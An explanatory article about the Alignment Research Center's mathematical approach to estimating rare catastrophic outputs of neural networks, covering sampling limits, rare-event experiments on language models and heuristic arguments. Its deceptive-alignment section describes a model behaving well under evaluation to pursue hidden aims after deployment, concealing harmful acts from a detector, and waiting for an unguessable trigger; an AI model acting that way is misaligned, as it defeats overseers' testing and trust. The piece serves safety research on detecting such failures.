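# Predicting AI behavior with mathematics: the Berkeley group profiled by The New York Times

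## The New York Times profile and the group it describes

In November 2026 The New York Times profiled a small group of mathematicians in Berkeley, California, who are looking for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system will do. They hope to find them before AI systems become uncontrollable. The group includes Mike Winer, a physicist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to calculate how often a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, will misbehave. ARC's researchers want to calculate this from the numbers inside the network, without waiting for it to misbehave.

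A visitor to ARC with a background in statistical physics compares this approach to bridge building in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an account from December 2025. Nobody would accept a bridge, the visitor writes, just because bridges seldom collapse. Engineers have to give quantitative physical reasons why it will stand through heat, heavy traffic and storms. AI developers have nothing comparable. They train a system, run it on many test cases and look at the results. The Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman (2026) made the general case for doing better in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, published in Time magazine at the end of the same month. He argued that mathematics gives a precise and reproducible understanding of what a technology rests on. ARC's program is one specific, and rather risky, attempt to get that understanding.

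### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Before that, according to his website, he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley. In AI research, "alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people intend. ARC uses a fairly narrow version, "intent alignment", which means training models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise try to manipulate and deceive people. ARC was founded out of concern that today's training methods, with enough computing power and data, would produce badly misaligned systems.

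For its first few years, ARC had a reputation for being unusually abstract, even among AI safety organizations. The December 2025 visitor had known it only for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, a model predicts what a bank's security camera will show. A burglar tampers with the camera, and the model correctly predicts footage of an undisturbed vault, although its internal computation contains information that the footage no longer matches the room. The problem is how to get the model to report that information. The visitor thought the problem made philosophical sense but had trouble turning it into an experiment that anyone could run on an existing system.

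That changed in 2025. Winer's June 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, covers roughly the previous fifteen months, which dates the change to about the spring of 2025. He credits the matching sampling principle and some related ideas, which gave the group a supply of concrete technical problems. The principle is a conjecture that calculating from a network's structure, given a suitable explanation of it, can always do at least as well as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. Work on the problems clarified some of the philosophy, which in turn suggested further problems. The change was large enough that Winer thinks the two previous public accounts of ARC's research, by Jacob Hilton and by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, miss much of what the group now considers central.

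Another researcher, writing on the Alignment Research Center's blog, called 2025 the fastest year of conceptual and theoretical progress since their internship there in 2022. These are insiders' judgments of their own work, and "fastest" is relative to a few slow years. But the visitor, a friendly guest rather than a staff member, had a similar impression and was struck most by how concrete the problems had become.

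Christiano was away in government for part of this period, as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back as executive director and that Hilton would stay on as vice president of research. Christiano still advises the federal center one day a week. According to the announcement, ARC wants to explain a network's behavior during training in terms of its internal workings, use those explanations to predict its behavior in new situations, and use the predictions to train networks to behave better. Christiano presents this as a backup plan in case more conventional safety methods fail, and he estimates only about a 10 percent chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time.

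MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a recruiting page from a program that places junior researchers with AI safety mentors, describes "a small non-profit research group" and lists five people who supervise work there. Besides Christiano and Winer, they are Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory from Leeds and worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback; Victor Lecomte, who studied computational complexity at Stanford; and Wilson Wu, who had worked on other mathematical approaches to understanding networks. "Mathematicians" is a fair description of the group if the word includes theoretical computer scientists and physicists. Christiano expects ARC to grow quickly in the months after his return.

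ARC works in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that houses some fifteen to twenty AI safety organizations, as the visitor learned on an introductory tour. The visitor spent two weeks there and compares ARC to a university computer science laboratory. Researchers have their own projects, meet regularly to work through whatever is stuck, publish papers and give talks. They spend much of an ordinary day at a whiteboard, arguing with colleagues about some hard problem in combinatorics. The staff also gave the visitor several small research problems, chosen to suit a statistical physicist. ARC hires through similar but longer visits, in which a candidate typically spends ten weeks as a visiting researcher and then receives a job offer if both sides are happy.

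The projects that MATS advertises give some idea of the group's daily work, and most are theoretical. A newcomer might devise an algorithm that estimates a network's average output, or try to break someone else's proposed algorithm by constructing a network on which it gives the wrong answer. Fewer projects involve programming the algorithms and testing how well they perform. AI systems increasingly do part of the work. Christiano reports that ARC's researchers use AI assistance extensively, and he was looking for an engineer to automate as much of the research as possible.

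### Networks, weights and averages

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For a chatbot, the incoming numbers encode a piece of text, and the outgoing ones give the probability of each possible next fragment. ARC has done much of its work on the simplest common design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer of an MLP multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In symbols, a layer with weights W turns an input x into φ(Wx), where φ is the fixed function. The weights determine what the network computes, so two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave completely differently.

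Training sets the weights automatically, usually starting from random values. A computer runs the network on examples and scores the output with a formula called the loss (lower is better). It works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The final weights scored well on the examples, but the procedure leaves no record of why.

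Someone can have every weight of a network in a file and still not know what the network will do. A very small network helps show why. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. It also has two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y, which is their sum.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | y = h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
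| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin flips are this network's input distribution, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible input. Here each of the four rows has probability 1/4. The expected value of the output is its average over the distribution, with each output counted in proportion to how likely its input is:

E[y] = ¼·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·0 + ¼·0 = 1.

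Most of ARC's work is about estimating expected values. This includes probabilities, because a probability is a kind of expected value. If every unacceptable output scores 1 and every other output scores 0, the average score is the probability that the network produces an unacceptable output.

In the table, the second input makes no difference to the output, since y is 1 + x₁ on all four inputs. Yet x₂ feeds into both internal units, with weights just as large as those on x₁. Its effect cancels out because of how the weights combine, which can't be seen from any one weight. Finding the cancellation requires working through the cases or doing some algebra.

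Two coin flips give four cases. With 300 coin flips there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a network with 300 inputs is tiny by modern standards. Checking every case is then infeasible. The algebra also becomes unmanageable, because each unit may be zero or active and each combination gives a different formula for the output. The largest models have trillions of weights, and their input distributions are much messier than coin flips. A company might care about all the messages its users will send next month, for example, and nobody can write down a rule that describes them.

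Christiano gives an example from the other end of the scale. GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, will solve a high proportion of mathematics problems generated at random from a simple recipe. Anyone can measure that proportion by running the model, but no one can deduce it from how the model works. Christiano points out that surprising results in physics and number theory have nearly always been explained eventually, well enough that the calculation roughly agrees with the experiment. He hypothesizes that neural networks differ from those cases only in being far more complicated. If that is wrong, and trained networks contain regularities that have no explanation much shorter than running the network, ARC's program will fail however good its mathematicians are.

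### What a physicist brings

Winer came to this work from a branch of physics that has long studied systems too large to work through case by case. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned his first degree in physics at MIT in 2019 and his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2024, with a dissertation on quantum chaos, and then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. By 2025 he was giving talks on how to estimate the outputs of neural networks. He gave one at a workshop on AI and physics in New York, where he met the visitor he later invited to ARC.

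Statistical physics derives the behavior of a whole from simple rules for its many parts. Nobody tracks the molecules in a tire, but a short calculation with averages gives the pressure. Winer's specialty includes a harder case, the spin glass. Picture a large number of tiny magnets, or spins, each of which points either up or down. Write sᵢ = +1 or −1 for the direction of spin i. In the simplest models the energy of the whole arrangement is

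E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs of spins that interact. The number Jᵢⱼ, the coupling, is positive if the two spins have lower energy when they agree and negative if they have lower energy when they differ. In an ordinary magnet all the couplings are positive and the spins line up. In a spin glass the couplings are random, some positive and some negative, and the spins can't satisfy all of them together. Three spins are enough to show the difficulty. If every pair would have lower energy by pointing in opposite directions, at least one pair has to lose. With many thousands of spins there are a huge number of different compromises, and finding the best one for a given set of couplings can be computationally intractable. Even so, physicists can calculate a good deal about such a material, for example its typical energy and the temperature at which it freezes into one of the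 compromises.

The resemblance to a neural network is close enough to be useful. Both have many simple units, and a large table of numbers determines how the units influence one another. A 2024 paper that Winer wrote with Richard Barney and Victor Galitski turns this resemblance into an exact correspondence, with neurons as spins and weights as couplings. Before training, when the weights are random, the network corresponds to a kind of spin glass. During training, the glass gives way to a hidden order. A 2025 paper he wrote with the mathematician Boris Hanin treats the output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights as the energy of its input. Physicists' tools for states of very low energy can then help determine which inputs produce extreme outputs. MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)* jokingly lists the complex behaviors that simple objects can produce as "magnetism, glassiness,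 or scoring 87% on GPQA", a test of graduate-level science questions for language models.

The analogy calls for caution for two reasons. First, theories of spin glasses mostly describe what is typical when the couplings are drawn at random, whereas ARC wants to understand one particular network, whose weights may not be typical. Second, the theories depend on that randomness. Training changes the weights so that they work together, which removes much of the independence that makes the physicists' averages accurate. So it isn't surprising that ARC's clearest successes so far concern networks with random weights.

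### Deceptive alignment

Suppose x₂ is no longer a coin flip, and the small network in the table receives x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 3. The output is then 2. Someone who had tested the network on all four original inputs, and so had a complete record of its behavior on that distribution, would have expected 0, because the output was 0 every time x₁ was −1. The network's dependence on x₂ was already in its weights, but it didn't show in the outputs when x₂ was a coin flip.

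Deceptive alignment is a version of this problem in which a model behaves well during training and testing because good behavior serves other aims, which it would pursue later. A model has an "aim" in this sense if its outputs reliably steer toward some outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desire. Suppose that training produces a model with a long-term aim its developers never intended, and that the model can tell when it is being evaluated, as Christiano believes current systems already can. Almost any such aim is easier to achieve after wide deployment, and developers are more likely to deploy a model that looks well behaved. The model therefore scores well, training reinforces whatever produced the score, and further training may make the model more capable without correcting the aim. Christiano does not think current systems are like this. He describes them as fixated on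 the task in front of them, and as likely to seize control only if that would help with the task. But he thinks training could drift toward models with long-term aims, and that developers would have trouble noticing, because such a model's answers could look the same as a consistently honest model's on every test they ran.

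## Why testing cannot measure very rare failures

Tests may fail to separate an honest model from a deceptive one, but a developer would still like to know how likely a given model is to do something terrible after release. Let M be the model, x an input drawn from a distribution D, and C a detector, a program that scores an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The catastrophe probability is then the expected value

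E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

The catastrophe probability is defined for a particular input distribution D. If D contains only this year's messages, a model that misbehaves only on messages dated 2030 has a probability of zero.

### Training against a detector

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a simple training scheme based on this expected value. A developer first builds the detector, for example by having a team of GPT-5 models investigate each output at length. A search procedure then changes D to raise the expected value, which in practice means finding kinds of input that make the model fail, while the developer adjusts the weights of M to lower the value on those inputs.

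Suppose the search finds that the model sabotages a program when the request seems to come from a system administrator. The search shifts D toward such requests, training changes the weights until the sabotage stops, and the search moves on to other inputs. If this continues until no D the search can find gives a value noticeably above zero, the developer has some reason to trust the model on inputs nobody tried. Machine learning researchers call the general technique adversarial training.

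ARC considers this a fine starting point with two serious weaknesses. A model more capable than the detector could produce a catastrophic output that the detector scores as 0. Training may even push the model that way, since hiding a harmful act lowers the expected value just as well as not committing it. (ARC hopes to deal with this by examining how the model arrived at an output as well as the output itself.)

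Even with a perfect detector for catastrophes, a developer would still have to estimate their probability, and estimate it again each time the model changes. The obvious method, running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, fails when they are very rare. If the true probability is one in a billion and each test uses 10,000 runs, the count will almost certainly be zero both before and after a change to the model, so the developer can't tell whether the change helped.

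### The arithmetic of sampling

Run the model on N random inputs, count k failures, and estimate the failure rate as k/N. If the true rate is p, the typical error of this estimate, its standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. This is still practical for common failures. If a model gets 30 percent of questions wrong, 10,000 runs are enough to measure that rate to within about half a percentage point.

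For rare failures, an estimate with an error of half a percentage point is useless. The error must be small relative to the failure rate p. When p is small, the relative error after N runs is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures. If the rate is one in a million, collecting that many takes about 100 million runs.

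A developer might settle for an upper limit on the failure rate, p. The chance of N clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. This chance falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3. N clean tests therefore support an upper limit of about 3/N at 95 percent confidence, because at any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 percent.

| True failure rate | Runs to measure it within about 10% | Clean runs to rule out anything higher, at 95% confidence |
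|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 thousand | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30 thousand |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Estimating a very low failure rate by sampling can be less accurate than guessing zero without testing. If the true rate is p, guessing zero gives a squared error of p². Sampling N runs gives an average squared error of about p/N, which is larger than p² whenever p is below 1/N. For example, if the rate is one in a million and each test has 10,000 runs, about 99 tests in 100 contain no failure and give an estimate of zero. The remaining one contains a failure and gives an estimate a hundred times too high.

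Very low failure rates matter because people use AI systems so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior occurs about 2,500 times a day. To expect no more than one catastrophe a year, a company would need a rate of about one in 900 billion messages. Supporting that rate by testing would take nearly three trillion tests without a failure, equal to three years of the product's entire traffic. A company can find ordinary faults by releasing the product and learning from complaints, but this is a poor way to find failures that must not happen even once.

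### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC has an invented example of how knowing a system's structure could help. Suppose that the detector C outputs 1 only when three conditions P₁, P₂ and P₃ all hold for the model's output. Suppose also that someone understands the model and the input distribution well enough to know that the three conditions are independent, so that one of them holding makes the others no more or less likely. Then

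E[C(M(x))] = Pr(P₁) × Pr(P₂) × Pr(P₃).

If a catastrophe requires three conditions, and each holds with probability one in a million, multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Brute-force sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe, which would take about a million years at 2.5 billion runs a day. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million runs, or three million in total, and fewer if someone also understands the structure of the conditions.

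Both totals are only orders of magnitude, because a one-in-a-million condition is expected to occur just once in a million runs. Measuring all the conditions to within 10 percent would take 300 million runs in total, while measuring the catastrophe directly to the same precision would take 10²⁰, several hundred billion times as many.

The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If P₂ and P₃ always occurred when P₁ did, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. A few million runs would probably reveal a link that strong, because the three conditions would keep occurring together. A weaker link could raise the joint probability to 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and still not show up in three million runs. The sample therefore cannot establish that the conditions are independent. ARC also acknowledges that real networks will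 have far more complicated structure than three separate conditions.

### The 2024 experiment on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern (not Wilson Wu), and Hilton tried several ways to improve on plain sampling, using real but very small language models. ARC called the study its first empirical paper. One intended use was catching deceptive alignment. A developer could choose an input distribution D broad enough to give some probability, however tiny, to any input the model might receive after release, and estimate the probability of catastrophe on D. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model couldn't satisfy it by accident.

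The experiment used small models with one, two or four layers. They were transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Each model takes in a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring token as the output, so all the randomness was in the input. They wrote eight recipes for random inputs, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and jumbled Spanish, and drew each token in an input independently. They then estimated the probability that the model would output a particular token, which stood in for a catastrophe.

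To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per recipe. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, usually 256 for each model and recipe. Each method had to estimate these probabilities but was limited to about 65,536 runs, with which plain sampling almost always returns zero. Even 4.3 billion runs give imprecise values at the bottom of the range. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up about four times, so its measured rate has a standard error of around 50 percent.

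Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, where the event is more common, and then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution counts a thousandth as much. The token-by-token version favored individual input tokens that tended to raise the target token's score. The random-walk version moved through complete inputs by swapping one token at a time, using a rule adapted from a program that finds jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules.

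The other two methods used numbers the model computes on ordinary random inputs. One fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then estimated how often the gap would close. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), recorded the model's internal numbers just before the output on 65,536 inputs. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and QLD counted how many of them would produce the target token. If an event of probability 10⁻⁹ requires both parts to be unusual at once, each part may only need a value that occurs about once in 30,000 runs, which is common enough to appear in a sample of 65,536.

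Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average scores over the eight recipes (lower is better):

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
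| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every model size, but none of the methods was accurate. On the four-layer model, the random walk cut the loss by 44 percent compared with the constant guess, and QLD cut it by 18 percent. A loss of 1.48 is slightly worse than the loss from estimates that are ten times too high on every token. The reported losses also make the methods look better than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody with a real model would have. They made this adjustment because many raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite.

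ARC remained more interested in the method that performed worse, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, and sometimes nobody can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But treating the scrambling as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling would have the same problem with a deceptive model that waited for an equally unguessable signal.

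The other reason to estimate failure rates from a model's internal numbers is that training the model to lower such an estimate might suppress failures that no search had found. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. QLD wasn't good enough for this. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved for a while and then leveled off, still behind importance sampling, because it assumed that its two parts were independent when they were uncorrelated but not really independent.

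### Later attempts, 2025 and 2026

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a method called splitting to the same models and tokens. Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The program keeps a population of possible internal states of the model, discards those that fall short of the next step, copies the rest and perturbs them slightly. The method doesn't need to find an input that triggers the event, but it relies on an approximate formula for which internal states are likely.

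They also scored the methods without the curve that used the true answers, and the 2024 ranking looked less secure. The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about tied with QLD on the two-layer one, when the penalties for guessing too high and too low were roughly equal. QLD beat splitting when the penalties for guessing too low were much heavier, because it tends to overestimate. Someone screening for catastrophes might reasonably prefer that bias, but a method that wins because it overestimates hasn't measured the probability very well.

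Other researchers have moved on to full chat models, usually fixing the question and estimating how often the model's varying answers will be harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

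The researchers made a deliberately unsafe version of each model, by shifting its internal numbers in a direction associated with harmful answers, so that they didn't have to generate 10,000 answers every time. They used importance sampling, drawing answers from the unsafe version and reweighting the results, and matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could then test many rewordings of each request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19 percent in the worst of 25 paraphrases. The one-in-a-million figure is much less certain than the 19 percent, since 10,000 brute-force samples can't confirm a rate that low. Still, the jump shows that a model that rarely fails on one wording may fail far more often on another.

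In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used random walks through complete texts. Angell and colleagues note that those experiments were about the readability of stories from a tiny model, not safety failures. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tried a method that samples only from the original model. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the method pauses them at intervals and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that the final estimate stays correct on average. For a toxic continuation of a children's story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but a version that grouped answers only by how toxic they already looked was less efficient.

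Cutting the number of runs by a factor of two to twenty is useful when runs are expensive, but it does little to help measure a failure rate of one in a trillion. Testing also still depends on a judge that can recognize harm.

Researchers can instead run fewer tests and extrapolate from the results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, estimated each test question's chance of drawing out a bad answer. On a suitable scale, the ten highest chances fell roughly on a straight line, which they extended to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the actual value.

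That is impressive for so little testing, but the forecast assumes that later questions come from the same distribution and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. If a model misbehaves only on a signal that none of the 900 questions contains, the ten highest values may not reveal it.

ARC's own result from May 2026 is far stronger, though on a far easier problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an internal value in a multilayer perceptron with random weights would pass a high threshold. The algorithm calculates how the weights transform the whole input distribution, without running any inputs through the network. It had a relative error under 30 percent for probabilities of around two in a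 million, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. By the square-root rule, plain sampling would need about six million runs to be as accurate.

The estimate varies smoothly with the network's weights, so a developer could in principle train the network to lower it and reduce the chance of an event that had never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues expect their current algorithm to stop working well partway through such training, because its accuracy guarantees hold only while the weights are random.

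## Estimating by assuming independence until shown otherwise

ARC's preference for calculating over sampling has a long history in mathematics. When mathematicians can't prove what a quantity is, they often estimate it by treating its parts as independent unless they know of a reason not to, and they revise the estimate when someone finds a connection between the parts. This kind of reasoning is called a heuristic argument. Multiplying the probabilities of the three catastrophe conditions in ARC's invented example is a simple case, except that those conditions were already known to be independent.

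### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes as its main example the question of how many such pairs there are below some large number N, following a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao.

By the prime number theorem, the share of numbers near n that are prime is about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. It is extremely hard to calculate how often n and n + 2 are both prime, so the heuristic argument treats the two events as independent and multiplies:

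Pr(n and n + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln n × 1/ln n = 1/(ln n)².

Adding this up over every n below N gives the expected number of pairs, which is roughly N/(ln N)² when N is very large. For N = 100 million, the full sum is about 333,500.

The true count is 440,312, so the guess is about a quarter too low. The reason is that n and n + 2 aren't really independent. Every prime above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 pulls the other way. An ordinary number avoids being a multiple of 3 two times in three. But a prime n above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then n + 2 is a multiple of 3. So n + 2 avoids it only half the time, and the estimate needs a factor of (1/2)/(2/3), or 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives the factor

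p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

This is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and it approaches 1 as p grows. Multiplying 2 by all of these factors gives about 1.32. The corrected estimate for N = 100 million is 440,368, which is off by 56 pairs.

Some of the remaining error is chance. The uncorrected method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is a little surprising but needs no further explanation.

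Overlooking a connection can cause a far larger error. Applied to n and n + 1, the same method again predicts about N/(ln N)² prime pairs below N, and infinitely many overall, with probability 1. But one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A probability from a heuristic argument accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the presumption of independence was wrong.

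Sometimes the connection is much harder to see. By Fermat's last theorem, a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Among the a³ whole numbers just above a³, exactly a have the form a³ + b³ with b no larger than a, and about 0.26a are cubes. If these properties are independent, the expected number of whole numbers with both is a × 0.26a/a³, or 0.26/a. The sum over all a grows slowly but without limit, so this heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, including about four with a up to a million.

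There are no solutions up to a million, which had a probability of about 5 percent according to the argument. This suggests a mistake in the argument but doesn't prove one. The mistake is treating solutions for different values of a as independent when they depend on each other. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

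Christiano and colleagues consider failures like this one unusual. For the related equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were no solutions, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. The heuristic argument was right, and a counterexample to Euler's conjecture turned up in 1988. The smallest has d = 422,481. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal definition of a good argument, they were partly measuring their own ability to persuade.

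The same presumption works in physics. If 15 billiard balls start on the left half of a frictionless table and move in random directions, we can estimate the chance that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. An exact answer requires tracking 60 numbers, the position and velocity coordinates of all the balls. Treating the balls as independent reduces this to four numbers for one typical ball and gives a chance of almost exactly 50 percent. The calculation would be no harder for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate.

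### Two gates with a shared input

A logic circuit is a closer relative of a neural network. It passes zeros and ones through a series of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose three fair coin flips set the inputs a, b and c, and the circuit computes

g = a AND b,  h = b AND c,  output = g AND h.

If we assume independence at every gate, g and h are each 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so we estimate that the output is 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three coins come up 1. The estimates for g and h are correct, but the last step introduces an error because g and h share the input b and so tend to be 1 together.

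Once someone notices the shared input, the estimate is easy to correct. If b is 0, the output is 0. If b is 1, then g equals a and h equals c, which are independent, so the output is 1 with probability 1/4. Averaging the two cases gives 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The calculation still uses independence, but only after accounting for the shared input.

A shared input can also make the estimate too high. In the 2022 paper's example, the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each input is 1 with probability 3/8, so presuming independence puts the chance that the gate outputs 1 at 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47 percent. But the inputs depend on a common gate and usually agree, so the true chance is 25 percent.

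In a circuit with thousands of gates, many pairs of gates depend on some of the same earlier gates or inputs. Tracking every connection among every group of gates would take far too long, so someone has to specify which connections matter.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted to separate finding a connection from working out how it changes the estimate, and to have a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, do the second job. It takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a list of arguments π₁, …, πₙ in a formal language, and returns a best guess of Y, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). It doesn't look for arguments itself, just as a proof checker only checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. But a heuristic estimator returns a number even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker can't confirm a statement without a complete proof.

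*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a toy example, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a reasonable guess for each of the twenty digits is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Another, showing that the digit for √102 is 4, changes it back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

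The 2022 paper has six requirements for a good estimator:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that X is at least zero, the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments come with it. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone. |
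| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y. |

The requirements about irrelevance and independence are informal because nobody had exactly defined "irrelevant" or "connects". Even so, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements.

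They did not require a valid argument to always bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that requirement might seem obvious. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof, though valid, has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this by presenting only the positive terms of a long sum. Letting an opponent present negative terms doesn't always help. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, before they are gradually scaled down, each argument for a high total moves the estimate further than each argument for a low one. In the paper's example, the debate pushes the estimate toward infinity, although the true sum is finite. Christiano and colleagues think only badly behaved quantities cause this much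 trouble, but they admit that the whole project would be in doubt if ordinary quantities did too.

### Why the candidates fail

A very simple estimator accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyze. A sensible guess for AB is 1/4. The midpoint rule gives 1/2, because the tightest bounds anyone can prove for AB are 0 and 1. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), for (1 − A)B and for (1 − A)(1 − B). One of these four products must be 1 and the other three must be 0, so the products add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

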